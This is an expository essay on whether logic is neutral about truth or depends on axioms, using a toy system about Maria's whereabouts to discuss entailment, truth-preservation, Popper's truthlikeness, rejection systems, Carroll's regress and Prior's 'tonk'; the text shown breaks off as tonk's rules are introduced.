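# Is logic neutral about truth, or does everything depend on the axioms?

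## What a logical system is, and four things "neutral" can mean

Logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises. Logicians make this study exact by building logical systems. A logical system has a language, some starting sentences called axioms, and rules for deriving further sentences. There is little dispute about how such systems work, but more about what they do for someone who wants to believe what is true.

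One view is that a logical system only organises the axioms a person puts into it. The same rules lead to truths from good axioms and can lead to falsehoods from bad ones, so everything depends on the choice of axioms.

The opposing view is that logic favours truth. Its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, and the contradictions it reveals expose errors. Logical argument may also help whoever is right because, as Scott Alexander wrote in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), logic done right "can only prove things that are true".

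Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Proofs, Implications, and Models* (2012) that "Logic is there to preserve truth, not to create truth." People who think logic favours truth could cite the first half of this slogan, and people who think the axioms decide everything could cite the second. Getting further requires examining the parts of a logical system, and a very small one is enough.

### A system with two simple sentences

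The philosopher Timothy Williamson starts *The patterns of reality* with a very easy puzzle. Maria is either at home or in the office. She is not at home. Where is she?

A system for this puzzle needs two simple sentences, "Maria is at home" and "Maria is in the office", or H and O for short. Its language consists of H, O and whatever one can build from them with "not" and "or": if A and B are sentences, then so are "not A" and "(A or B)". The brackets are there to prevent double meanings. Without them, "not H or O" could mean that Maria is either away from home or in the office, or it could mean that she is in neither place. (Where no confusion threatens, one can leave the outer brackets off.)

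An axiom is a sentence used in a system without proof. Maria's system has two, "H or O" and "not H". A rule of inference lets you infer a sentence from other sentences of certain forms. Her system has only one, disjunctive syllogism, which lets you infer "B" from "A or B" and "not A". The two axioms and this rule are enough to prove "O".

1. H or O (axiom)
2. not H (axiom)
3. O (from lines 1 and 2, by the rule)

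Line 3 is a theorem, a sentence derivable from the axioms by the rules. A person or a computer can check the proof by comparing the shapes of the lines with the shape of the rule, without knowing anything about Maria. The same holds for far larger systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes that, given the axioms and the rules, one can always decide whether a finite sequence of formulas is a genuine derivation.

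Both of Maria's axioms are non-logical axioms, because each says something about a particular subject and might be wrong about it. A logical axiom, such as "H or not H", is meant to hold for any subject. This example is an instance of excluded middle, the principle that "A or not A" is true for any sentence A. Some systems include such sentences among their axioms, and others derive them from rules. The system in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) has fifteen rules and no axioms, and it proves "A or not A" in ten lines from no premises.

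### Models, entailment and validity

So far the system is only a set of rules for manipulating symbols. To talk about truth, we need models. A model is a possible way for things to be, detailed enough to make every sentence of the language true or false. A language with two simple sentences has four models, because each sentence can be true or false independently of the other.

| Model | H | O | H or O | not H |
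|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | true |
| 4 | false | false | false | true |

Model 1 fits a Maria whose office is in her house. Model 4 puts her somewhere else altogether, perhaps on a train.

Only model 3 makes both axioms true, and it also makes O true, so the axioms entail O. Premises entail a conclusion when every model that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true, and an argument is valid when its premises entail its conclusion. A rule is truth-preserving if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Disjunctive syllogism is truth-preserving, but a rule for inferring "A" from "A or B" would not be, since in model 3 "H or O" is true and H is false. A logical truth is a sentence true in every model, as "H or not H" is in all four rows.

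In richer languages nobody can draw up the table. A model for the language of *Classical Logic* consists of a collection of objects and an interpretation, which assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each simple predicate. There are infinitely many such models, and Yudkowsky presents a proof as a way around the impossible job of inspecting them all. If each step has an approved form, the conclusion holds in every model where the premises do, and one can check the steps without looking at any model.

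A valid argument can still have false premises. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid because it is impossible for both premises to be true and the conclusion false. Textbooks call an argument "sound" only if it is valid and its premises are true, so this one is not sound.

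An argument can also be invalid when its premises and conclusion are all true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that every pope lives in the Vatican and John Paul II lives there, so John Paul II is a pope. While he was pope, all three sentences were true, but the argument was still invalid. It has the same form as "all basketballs are round, the Earth is round, therefore the Earth is a basketball". On the usual account, validity depends on an argument's form, not on whether the sentences that fill the form happen to be true.

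We can also study consistency without knowing where Maria is. Axioms are consistent if we cannot derive both a sentence and its negation from them. Maria's two axioms are consistent, but adding "not O" as a third would make them inconsistent, because we can derive O from the first two.

In most systems, a contradiction makes every sentence derivable. Suppose the system also had a rule for passing from "A" to "A or B", which looks harmless, since "A or B" is true whenever "A" is. From O one could then derive "O or X", where X is any sentence, and from "O or X" and "not O" one could derive X by disjunctive syllogism. The principle that a contradiction entails every sentence is called explosion. Classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics textbooks, accepts both explosion and excluded middle. Some logicians reject one or the other.

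### Derivable and true

If someone says Maria's system "gives" O, they might mean that O is derivable, which depends on the axioms and the rules; that the axioms entail O, which depends on the models; or that O is true, which depends on where Maria is.

If Maria is on a train, O is derivable but false, because the axiom "H or O" is false, even though the proof contains no mistake. If she is in the office and we remove the axiom "not H", O is true but no longer derivable, because "H or O" alone does not entail it.

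Derivability and entailment can also differ. The sentence "O or H" is true in model 3, so the two axioms entail it, but Maria's system can't derive it with its only rule. If we added a bad rule, such as one that lets us infer "A" from "A or B", the system could derive H, which the axioms do not entail.

Logicians have proved that classical logic has neither fault. It is sound, meaning that any sentence derived from a set of premises is entailed by them. Soundness here is a property of the whole system, not of a single argument. Classical logic is also complete, meaning that any sentence the premises entail can be derived from them. Kurt Gödel published a proof of completeness in 1930 for first-order logic, the part of logic that deals with "not", "and", "or", "if", "all" and "some". His more famous incompleteness theorems concern a different kind of completeness, a system's power to prove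 or refute every sentence of its language.

Soundness and completeness together make "derivable from these axioms" and "entailed by these axioms" coincide. Neither says anything about whether the axioms are true.

### Four senses of "neutral"

People who call logic neutral and people who deny it are often talking about different things.

They may have in mind neutrality about premises. Imagine a colleague who has just watched Maria board a train. The colleague can go through the three-line proof and agree that line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, while thinking that line 1 is false and line 3 is false too. Williamson makes the point generally: a few special cases aside, logic cannot tell anyone whether the premises or the conclusion of an argument are true, only how they are connected. (The special cases are presumably logical truths and contradictions.)

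A second sense is neutrality about subject matter. Disjunctive syllogism works as well for cars as for Maria's whereabouts. If Elizabeth owns a Honda or a Saturn, and she does not own a Honda, then she owns a Saturn. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who seems to have coined the phrase "topic-neutral", offered a rough test for it in 1954. Words are topic-neutral if a foreigner who understands only those words in an English paragraph gets no clue what the paragraph is about.

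The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constants* (2005) finds the test too vague, since even "because" or "was always" gives some clue, and distinguishes two sharper ideas. One is indifference to which object is which. "Is taller than" distinguishes a horse called Lucky Feet from the Statue of Liberty, but "is identical with" does not. The exact version of this idea uses shuffles, in which each object either takes another's place or keeps its own. An expression passes only if it picks out the same things after every possible shuffle, whatever the objects are. For example, a shuffle of the letters A to E could send A to C, C to E, E to D and D to A, leaving B alone. "Is a letter from A to E" still picks out the same five letters. But "is a vowel" picked out A and E, which the shuffle turns into C and D, so it is not neutral.

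The other idea is usefulness in reasoning about any subject. Arithmetic shows that the two ideas differ. It fails the shuffling test because it singles out particular objects, such as the number 0, but it is arguably useful for reasoning about any subject, since anything can be counted. The logician George Boolos doubted whether even the core of logic is as topic-neutral as people claim, since one could say that it is about negation, conjunction, identity, "all" and "some".

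"Neutral" can also mean neutral between rival theories. Williamson's New York Times essay *Logic and Neutrality* (2012) describes, and then attacks, a picture of logic as an umpire that imposes a few basic rules on every side of a dispute without taking part. Suppose two detectives agree that either Mary or Mark committed a murder, but one suspects Mary and the other suspects Mark. Both can accept that if Mary is innocent, Mark did it, which gives them common ground without favouring either suspect.

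On one version of the umpire picture, logic carries no information, because information rules out possibilities. In the table of models, the axiom "H or O" rules out one of the four models and "not H" rules out two, whereas "H or not H" rules out none and so, on this view, is neutral. Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in *The 'logic-as-umpire' view of logic* (2012), traces the view of logic as an umpire to Immanuel Kant, for whom general logic dealt with the form of thought and had no connection to objects. Kant held that nobody could rationally debate the laws of logic, since any debate already presupposes them. The detectives are an easy case, however, because they share a logic. Two people do not fully share a logic if they disagree about whether "it is raining or it is not" holds when only a few drops are falling.

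The remaining sense is neutrality between truth and falsehood, and the two opening views disagree most directly about this one. A rule that passes from "A and B" to "A" preserves truth, because a true premise guarantees a true conclusion. A rule that passes from "A" to "A and B" preserves falsehood just as reliably, since "A and B" is false whenever "A" is. Classical logic has the first rule but not the second, whereas a designer who was neutral in this sense would have no reason to prefer either.

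So someone can hold that logic is neutral about premises but not between truth and falsehood. It is harder to say how much the preference for truth-preserving rules matters. Validity excludes only one combination, true premises with a false conclusion, and what happens in the other combinations is partly a matter of counting.

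## What deduction does with true axioms and with false ones

A valid argument cannot have true premises and a false conclusion. *Proofs, Implications, and Models* illustrates this with an argument about kittens. All kittens are little, and everything little is innocent, so all kittens are innocent. The conclusion is false only if some kitten is guilty. That kitten is either not little, which makes the first premise false, or little, which makes the second premise false. The same reasoning applies to every model that contains a guilty kitten, whatever real kittens are like.

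A proof is a series of such steps, and it can guarantee its conclusion only if every step is valid. Yudkowsky shows this with a well-known false proof that 2 = 1.

| Line | Equation | Step | With x = y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = y = 1 | premise | 1 = 1, true |
| 2 | x² = xy | multiply both sides by x | 1 = 1, true |
| 3 | x² − y² = xy − y² | subtract y² from both sides | 0 = 0, true |
| 4 | (x + y)(x − y) = y(x − y) | factor | 0 = 0, true |
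| 5 | x + y = y | cancel (x − y) | 2 = 1, false |
| 6 | 2 = 1 | put 1 for x and for y | 2 = 1, false |

Working out each line in numbers reveals the mistake. Line 4 is true and line 5 is false, so the step between them does not preserve truth. That step cancels (x − y), which means dividing by it, and x − y is 0. The same move would lead from the true equation 3 × 0 = 2 × 0 to 3 = 2.

Multiplying both sides of an equation by 0 is truth-preserving, and it turns the false equation 3 = 2 into the true equation 0 = 0. Adding 1 to both sides is also truth-preserving, but it turns 3 = 2 into 4 = 3, which is still false. So a truth-preserving step can lead from a falsehood to a truth or to another falsehood, and one may ask how often each happens.

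### Counting true and false consequences

Yudkowsky describes how someone who had never heard of logic might reason about kittens. They could imagine many random universes, throw out those that break a rule they already believe, and look at what is true in the rest. Doing this for all possible models would show them exactly what their beliefs entail.

With the two simple sentences about Maria, H ("Maria is at home") and O ("Maria is in the office"), there are only four models, so we can work through them by hand. If she is on a train, H and O are both false, and model 4 is the actual world.

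Two sentences express the same proposition here if they are true in exactly the same models, so "H or O" and "O or H" count once. A proposition can be true or false in each of the four models, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 propositions. Eight of them are true in the actual world, model 4, because a proposition that is true there can still be true or false in each of the other three models. There would be eight whichever model were actual.

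Each model also has a pair of axioms that describes it completely, as "H" and "not O" describe model 2. Each pair has eight consequences, which are the eight propositions true in its model. All four pairs are consistent and the same rules apply to each, so the rules don't determine which pair to start from.

Maria's original axioms, "H or O" and "not H", are both true only in model 3. These are their eight consequences, sorted by whether they are true when she is on the train.

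| False | True |
|---|---|
| not H and O | not H |
| O | not H or O |
| H or O, but not both | not both H and O |
| H or O | H or not H |

Four of the consequences are false in model 4 and four are true in it. Each row of the table pairs one of each kind. The sentence on the right is true in the same models as the sentence on the left, and also in model 4. Both sentences follow from the axioms because the axioms are false in model 4, so a consequence can be either true or false there.

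The argument works for any language with a finite number n of simple sentences. Such a language has N = 2ⁿ models and 2ᴺ propositions, half of them true in the actual world. Joining all the axioms with "and" gives a single axiom A. If A is true in k of the N models, its consequences are the 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ propositions that are true in at least those k models.

If A is true in the actual world, then the actual world is one of the k models, and all the consequences are true in it.

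If A is false in the actual world, let D be the sentence that describes that world completely (for the train, "not H and not O"). For any false consequence C, A also entails "C or D", which is true because D is. For any true consequence T, A also entails "T and not D", which is false because D is true. This entailment holds because A entails T and is false in the only model where D is true. These two steps undo each other, so the true and false consequences pair off, and each kind makes up exactly half of the total.

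When the axioms are inconsistent, k = 0, because no model makes them all true. There is then no model in which the axioms are all true and a sentence X is false, whatever X is, so they entail all 2ᴺ propositions, half of which are true. This is explosion again, reached through models instead of rules. Some logics avoid explosion, and the count does not apply to them.

A randomly chosen consequence of a false axiom is no more likely to be true than a proposition chosen at random from all propositions. This is so even if most of the axioms are true. Ninety-nine true axioms and one false one together have the same share of false consequences as a hundred false ones, although anything derived from the ninety-nine alone is still true.

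But people rarely pick consequences at random. A friend who only wants to know whether to ring Maria's doorbell gets the right answer, "not H", from her false axioms. A false theory can give true answers to every question its users happen to ask, but not because deduction preserves truth. The count also works only for a finite language. With infinitely many simple sentences, there are infinitely many consequences of both kinds, so "half" has no clear meaning.

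There are 81 pairs of propositions in which one entails the other, counting each proposition as entailing itself. In each of the four models, both propositions can be true, both can be false, or only the conclusion can be true, so the number of pairs is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3.

| Premise | Conclusion | Entailments |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 27 |
| false | true | 27 |
| false | false | 27 |
| true | false | 0 |

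The conclusion is true in 54 of the 81 pairs and the premise in only 27. This tilt towards truth arises because a conclusion never rules out more models than its premise does, and a sentence that rules out fewer models is true in more of them. At the extreme, every proposition entails "H or not H", which is certain to be true but contains no information about Maria.

### Popper's attempt to rank false theories

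By this count, all false theories are equally bad, which is hard to accept. Suppose Maria is in the office after all. Ana thinks Maria's office is in Maria's house, and so believes "H and O". Ben believes "H and not O". Ana is wrong about one simple sentence and Ben about two, so Ana seems closer to the truth.

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted to say the same about scientific theories, so that science could progress through a series of strictly false theories. Around 1960 he suggested a definition, which Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) paraphrases. Theory A is at least as close to the truth as theory B if all the true consequences of B are consequences of A, and all the false consequences of A are consequences of B. A is strictly closer if, in addition, B is not at least as close as A.

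The definition already fails for Ana's and Ben's theories. Ben's theory entails that exactly one of H and O is true. That is correct, since Maria is in the office, but Ana's theory doesn't entail it, so the definition doesn't count Ana's theory as closer to the truth. It doesn't count Ben's as closer either, because Ana's theory entails O, which is true, and Ben's doesn't.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller published proofs that the same thing happens with any two different false theories. In a finite language, the count above proves this. If all the true consequences of a false theory B are also consequences of a false theory A, then A has at least as many true consequences as B. If all of A's false consequences are also B's, then A has at most as many false ones. But a false theory has as many true consequences as false ones, so all these numbers are equal. A and B therefore have the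 same consequences and are the same theory.

*Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a proof that does not depend on counting. Let A and B be false theories, and let f be any false consequence of A.

- Suppose that A has a true consequence a that B lacks. Then "a and f" is a false consequence of A. B does not entail it, because B would then entail a. So A also has a false consequence that B lacks.
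- Suppose that B has a false consequence g that A lacks. The sentence "if f then g" is true, since in classical logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. B entails it, because B entails g. A does not, because A entails f and would then entail g as well. So B also has a true consequence that A lacks.

A false theory cannot gain a truth without gaining a falsehood, or lose a falsehood without losing a truth. As Smith (1984) puts it in *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude*, one theory could be closer to the truth than another on Popper's definition only if the closer theory contained no false sentences. But Popper had wanted the definition for theories that do contain them. According to Mapping Ignorance, he responded that a precise logical definition wasn't necessary.

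Later philosophers developed definitions that avoid this failure. A basic approach is to count the simple sentences a theory gets right, which puts Ana ahead of Ben. But the result depends on which sentences count as simple. Another language could have the simple sentences H and E, where E means that exactly one of H and O is true. It would express the same 16 propositions, with the same entailments between them. With Maria in the office, H is false and E is true. Ana's theory is then wrong about both, and Ben's is wrong only about H, so Ben is ahead. There may be good reasons to prefer the original language, but they don't come from entailment.

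### A system that derives falsehoods

The 81 entailments have the same structure if you reverse their direction and swap truth with falsity. A true premise entails only true conclusions, so any premise that entails a false conclusion must be false. A false premise can entail either a true or a false conclusion, and a true conclusion can follow from either a true or a false premise.

So you could build a system for deriving falsehoods. Instead of axioms, it has a list of sentences that someone takes to be false, and its rule lets you add any sentence that entails a listed sentence or several of them joined by "or". If Maria is on the train, the list could be "H" and "O". From these you can derive all eight false propositions, including "H or O", "H and O", and "O and not H", but no true ones.

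A mistake in the list does the same damage as a mistake in the axioms. If Maria is in the office, "O" should not be on the list. The system still derives the same eight propositions, but four of them are now true.

Logicians have studied systems of this general kind for about a century. Jan Łukasiewicz, a Polish logician, introduced rejection as a counterpart to assertion in a paper of 1921, and published his first formal system for it in 1939, according to *Refutation systems*. Wybraniec-Skardowska (2018), in *Rejection in Łukasiewicz’s and Słupecki’s Sense*, traces the idea to Aristotle, who sometimes showed that a form of argument was invalid by reducing it to one he had already rejected. Łukasiewicz added rejected axioms to the ordinary ones, and two rules of rejection to the ordinary rules:

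- Rejection by detachment: if the system asserts "if A then B" and rejects B, it must reject A.
- Rejection by substitution: if B is a substitution instance of A, and the system rejects B, it must reject A. (A substitution instance is what you get by replacing simple sentences with other sentences, the same way throughout.)

Rejection by detachment preserves falsehood, because if "if A then B" is true and B is false, A must be false. Rejection by substitution does not always preserve falsehood. Replacing O by "not H" turns "H and O" into "H and not H", which is false in every model, yet "H and O" is true in model 1. Substitution does preserve non-validity, the weaker property of not being a logical truth, because a form is not a logical truth if even one of its instances can be false. *What is refutation?* therefore treats both as rules that preserve non-validity.

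For example, suppose the only rejected axiom in classical logic is a contradiction, F. The system asserts "If (F or F) then F" because it is a logical truth. Since the system rejects F, it must also reject "F or F" by detachment. "F or F" is a substitution instance of "H or O", so the system must reject "H or O" too. It rejects "H or O" only because the formula is true in three of the four models rather than all of them, so the rejection does not mean that Maria is on a train.

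Łukasiewicz's student Jerzy Słupecki later gave an equivalent definition of rejection that needs no special rules. A sentence counts as rejected if one can derive a rejected axiom from it using the ordinary rules and theorems.

Non-theorems can be harder to derive than theorems. Aristotle's syllogistic, his logic of sentences such as "all S are P" and "some S are P", has 24 valid forms and 232 invalid ones. Łukasiewicz's two rules, with two rejected axioms, are enough to reject all 232. But some of the system's more complicated formulas were neither theorems nor rejected, and in 1938 Słupecki proved that no finite number of extra rejected axioms would fix this. The solution required a new rule for certain formulas with negative premises: if a conclusion does not follow from either of two negative sentences, it does not follow from both together. With this rule, a single rejected axiom is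 enough to make every formula either a theorem or rejected.

### Falsehoods, contradictions and non-theorems

Varzi (1992), in *Complementary Logics for Classical Propositional Languages*, dispenses with the asserted half. His system derives exactly the sentences that are not logical truths of a language with "not", "and" and "or". Its axioms are the simple sentences, and it has four rules:

- From a simple sentence, infer its negation.
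- From two sentences that contain exactly the same simple sentences, infer the two joined by "and".
- From two sentences that have no simple sentence in common, infer the two joined by "or".
- Replace any part of a sentence with an equivalent.

The restriction on "or" keeps logical truths out. H and O have no simple sentence in common, so they can both be false, and then "H or O" is false. H and "not H" share a simple sentence, so the rule does not let you join them into "H or not H", which can't be false.

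Varzi's system derives H, "not H", and even "H and not H", without deriving everything. Pulcini and Varzi (2018), in *Paraconsistency in classical logic*, therefore call such a system paraconsistent, the usual word for a logic without explosion. But deriving a sentence in this system does not mean asserting it. The system derives H and "not H" because neither is a logical truth.

Varzi also describes systems for contradictions, non-contradictions, contingencies (sentences true in some models and false in others) and non-contingencies. The table compares these systems with the one that starts from the listed falsehoods "H" and "O", in the case where Maria is on the train.

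| What the system derives | Propositions, out of 16 | False ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| Logical truths | 1 | 0 |
| Contradictions | 1 | 1 |
| Contingencies | 14 | 7 |
| Non-contingencies | 2 | 1 |
| Sentences that are not contradictions | 15 | 7 |
| Sentences that are not logical truths | 15 | 8 |
| Whatever entails "H or O" | 8 | 8 |

A system that derives all the non-theorems is thus a poor guide to what is false, since seven of its fifteen propositions are true. The system for contradictions derives only falsehoods and needs no information about Maria, but it derives just one of the eight false propositions. Finding the other seven requires knowing where she isn't. Likewise, logic alone gives the one logical truth, and the other seven truths need axioms about Maria.

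Varzi thinks logical truths are more interesting than non-theorems, even though a formal system can capture either. Every substitution instance of a logical truth is valid in richer languages, such as those with "all" and "some", whereas a non-theorem can have instances that are valid. This difference is no reason to prefer truths to falsehoods, because every substitution instance of a contradiction is also a contradiction. Swapping "and" with "or" throughout the axioms and rules of a system for logical truths is enough to turn it into a system for contradictions.

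### Why we read entailment forward

People use entailment in both directions. A scientist who derives a prediction from a hypothesis and finds the prediction false reasons backward to reject the hypothesis. Yet textbooks call the forward direction "inference" and collect theorems, and first courses don't teach students to derive falsehoods. If entailment works equally well both ways, something else must explain this emphasis on the forward direction.

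In "Truth" (1959), Michael Dummett compared truth with winning a game. One can describe a board game by its starting position, its permitted moves and a division of the final positions into "win" and "lose", but this description leaves out that the players are trying to win. A variant of chess in which each player tries to be checkmated would fit the same formal description as chess but be a different game. Dummett argued that one can likewise sort sentences into true and false and still leave out that people aim to make true statements, and that this aim is part of the concept of truth.

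The system that derives falsehoods is like the variant of chess. Someone could use it well to decide what to deny, but using it to decide what to assert would be a mistake, even though doing so breaks none of the system's rules.

Gottlob Frege, who founded modern logic in the late nineteenth century, tied logic to truth more closely than this. In "Der Gedanke" (1918), he wrote that the word "true" points the way for logic as "beautiful" does for aesthetics and "good" for ethics. All sciences aim at truth, he thought, but logic has the special task of discovering the laws of truth. These laws describe what being true consists in, not how people happen to think, and rules for correct thinking rest on them. Frege also believed that "It is true that I smell the odour of violets" has the same content as "I smell the odour of violets", so the word "true" adds nothing essential to a thought. In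 a passage that Truth and Power's *Frege on Truth and the Imperfection of Language* quotes, he wrote that for just this reason the word "seems fitted to indicate the essence of logic."

Even so, Dummett thought that Frege had missed the point of truth. Frege treated truth and falsity as two objects, the True and the False, which sentences stand for. This again sorts sentences without explaining why anyone should want theirs to be true rather than false.

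Meixner raises a more radical objection in *Is Logic the Science of the Laws of Truth?*, denying that modern logic has any special relation to truth. Logicians today will take any axioms and look for their models, or take any models and look for axioms. For example, they study one system in which time is dense, with another moment between any two, and another in which time goes in separate steps. They want to know truths about these systems, such as which formulas one can prove in them, but as logicians they don't care whether time is really dense. Logic seeks truths about its own subject, as any other science does.

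Meixner also defines logical consequence without using the word "true". An interpretation has a set of worlds and assigns each sentence a set of those worlds. "Not" takes the complement of a set, "and" takes the overlap of two sets, and "or" combines them. A conclusion follows from premises if, in every interpretation, the overlap of the premises' sets lies inside the conclusion's set. This definition makes exactly the same arguments valid as the usual one.

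Truth is defined only once some of the worlds are marked as actual. A sentence is then true if all the marked worlds lie in its set. Meixner shows that the familiar laws of truth depend on marking exactly one world. If two are marked, a sentence can hold in one and fail in the other, so neither it nor its negation is true. If none are marked, every sentence and its negation are true. Meixner holds that logic is primarily about how the contents of sentences contain one another, with the laws of truth as a welcome by-product, and so should not be called the science of truth.

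Meixner holds that containment explains truth preservation. That an apple is coloured contains that it is extended in space, and this is why "the apple is coloured" cannot be true unless "the apple is extended" is. This is Meixner's reply to the objection that the set of worlds belonging to a sentence is just the set of worlds where it is true, so the definition of containment already relies on truth. Whichever comes first, containment also has two directions. One set lies inside another exactly when the other surrounds it, and the definition gives no reason to start from the smaller set and move outward. Meixner gives a reason at the end of the paper, conceding that we care about logic largely because, in investigations that aim at truth, it leads from truths to further truths.

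Sher (2018), in *On the Explanatory Power of Truth in Logic*, begins with that use of logic. People want a great deal of knowledge but have limited minds, so they need inference as a shortcut from what they know to what they don't yet know. For this purpose, an inference has to pass on truth, but it doesn't have to pass on other properties, such as beauty or shortness. Passing on truth isn't enough to make an inference logical, though. The step from "New York City is in the United States" to "London is in Britain" goes from one truth to another, but it isn't a logical inference. A logical inference has to pass on truth in an especially wide range of possible situations, and it must do so because of the formal features of the sentences.

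Sher's main claim is that the world determines which rules do this. If something is either green or red, and nothing is green, it follows that something is red. This doesn't follow if the second premise is instead "something is green". Sher bases the valid argument on a general law that if at least one thing has one or the other of two properties, and nothing has the first, then something has the second. No such law supports the invalid argument. These laws hold whichever objects one considers, by the same kind of test as the shuffles of letters in the previous section, so they apply to every subject. The rules of logic can therefore be wrong, unlike the rules of chess. A rule is bad if its premises could be true while its conclusion is false, whatever logicians have agreed on.

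One could object that the law about properties only restates the rule, and that applying the law requires logic. Sher accepts some circularity. People can find mistakes by using parts of logic to examine other parts, together with mathematics and whatever else they know. Bertrand Russell, for example, used a good deal of logic to discover that Frege's system was inconsistent. On Sher's account, one of Frege's axioms, Basic Law V, had no formal law behind it. Sher also leaves open that an approach based on proof instead of truth might explain logic equally well.

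Sher's account is a good answer to the idea that rules of inference are mere conventions, and much of it fits Meixner's description of what logicians do. A logician can study both dense time and stepwise time, but a physicist who wants to reason about actual time has to choose. This doesn't show that the formal laws themselves favour truth. The law about green and red things also guarantees the backward step, that if nothing is red, at least one of the two premises is false. So the laws explain why the forward step is safe, while the wish for knowledge, Sher's starting point, explains why people take it. The laws also don't help with a false premise, such as Maria's "H or O" when she is on the train.

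## Whether the rules matter as much as the axioms

When Maria is on the train, her system goes wrong because the axiom "H or O" is false. But the choice of axioms alone decides whether a system leads to truth only if the rules are good. Whoever builds a system also chooses its rules, and can often choose whether to put a piece of logic into an axiom or a rule.

### One theorem, proved from axioms and from rules

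"If Maria is at home, then Maria is at home" is true in all four models. We can write it as H → H, with an arrow for "if … then". One way to prove it uses many axioms and a single rule, modus ponens, which lets you infer B from A and A → B. Every sentence of either of the following forms is an axiom, whatever sentences A, B and C are.

- Form 1: A → (B → A)
- Form 2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

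Form 1 means that a true sentence stays true if we add a condition. Form 2 allows modus ponens under a condition. If A implies both B → C and B, then A also implies C.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H → ((H → H) → H) | form 1, with H → H for B |
| 2 | (H → ((H → H) → H)) → ((H → (H → H)) → (H → H)) | form 2, with H → H for B and H for C |
| 3 | (H → (H → H)) → (H → H) | modus ponens, lines 1 and 2 |
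| 4 | H → (H → H) | form 1, with H for B |
| 5 | H → H | modus ponens, lines 4 and 3 |

Natural deduction, which Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski developed independently in the 1930s, has rules and no axioms. Its rules include modus ponens and conditional proof, which lets you assume A, derive B, and then infer A → B and drop the assumption. The proof then takes two lines.

1. H (assumption)
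2. H → H (by conditional proof, dropping the assumption)

For sentences built with "→" alone, the two systems have the same theorems. Conditional proof yields both forms of axiom. For form 1, if you assume A and then B, you still have A, so you can infer B → A, and then A → (B → A). Conversely, you can turn any derivation of B from the assumption A into a proof of A → B that uses only the axioms and modus ponens.

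Many other rules can be replaced with axioms in this way. Instead of disjunctive syllogism, Maria's system could have modus ponens and the axiom (H or O) → (not H → O). She could then derive O from her original axioms by using modus ponens twice.

Exchanging a rule for axioms takes some care. Modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", usually has a rule that if A is a theorem, so is "necessarily A". Replacing this rule with the axiom "A → necessarily A" would make every truth necessary, even the truth that Maria is on a train. The logician Saul Kripke found a better substitute, which Williamson describes in *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*. It turns each axiom A into an infinite family of axioms: A, "necessarily A", "necessarily necessarily A", and so on.

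We can also express claims about a particular subject as rules instead of axioms. Williamson notes that a simple physical theory may let someone infer "this will not float in water" from "this is a rock". (Pumice is an exception.) Likewise, we could replace Maria's axiom "H or O" with a rule for inferring "O" from "not H". If she is on the train, the only axiom left is true, but the system still derives the false sentence O because the same mistake is now in the rule.

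John Mayberry argued that a proof of A from some axioms shows only that A is true if the axioms are. In *Pratt on truth*, a post to a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt (1998) asked why Mayberry did not also add the condition that the rules are sound. Pratt wrote that an axiom is often understood as a rule with no premises, and that nothing in the formal system sharply distinguishes the two.

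### Carroll's regress

If rules can become axioms, one might try to turn all of them into axioms. Lewis Carroll, who was a mathematician as well as the author of *Alice in Wonderland*, published a dialogue in 1895 that shows why this fails. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Achilles has a notebook with two premises and a conclusion from Euclid's geometry:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
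- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z follows, and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept another premise:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts C and has Achilles write it down, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C. That is a further conditional, the Tortoise replies, so he should write it down too:

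- (D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D, and then E, which adds D to the list of conditions. When the narrator returns some months later, the Tortoise and Achilles have reached about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

Everything Achilles adds is true. A and B already entailed Z, so C, D and E do not rule out any further models. The notebook has enough premises, but someone still has to infer Z from them.

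The same thing happens to Maria's system if we remove its rule. With the axioms "H or O" and "not H" and no rules, its only theorems are those two axioms. Adding (H or O) → (not H → O) as an axiom gives it a third theorem, but it still can't derive O. Rules can replace axioms, as they do in natural deduction, but a system without rules can derive nothing beyond its axioms. Platonic Realms' *Carroll’s Paradox* concludes from the dialogue that even perfect axioms are not enough.

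According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, nobody replied to Carroll's note in his lifetime, though philosophers now treat it as a classic. *Created Already In Motion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applies the note to minds. A mind that believes X and "if X then Y" also needs what Yudkowsky calls a dynamic, a process that adds Y to its beliefs. A rock has no such process, and no argument can give it one. Writing down a description of the process doesn't help either, because a description doesn't carry out the process.

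One commenter objected that the regress would start again, since a mind would need a second dynamic telling it to run the first. Yudkowsky answered that "dynamics don't say things; they do things." This seems right, since a mind can infer Y without an instruction to do so, just as a stone can fall without one. But another commenter pointed out that having to start somewhere doesn't guarantee starting in the right place. A mind could just as well have a process that adds falsehoods.

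### Tonk

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior described a rule-based way of going wrong that needs no false axiom at all. He introduced a new connective, "tonk", with two rules:

- From A, infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", infer B.

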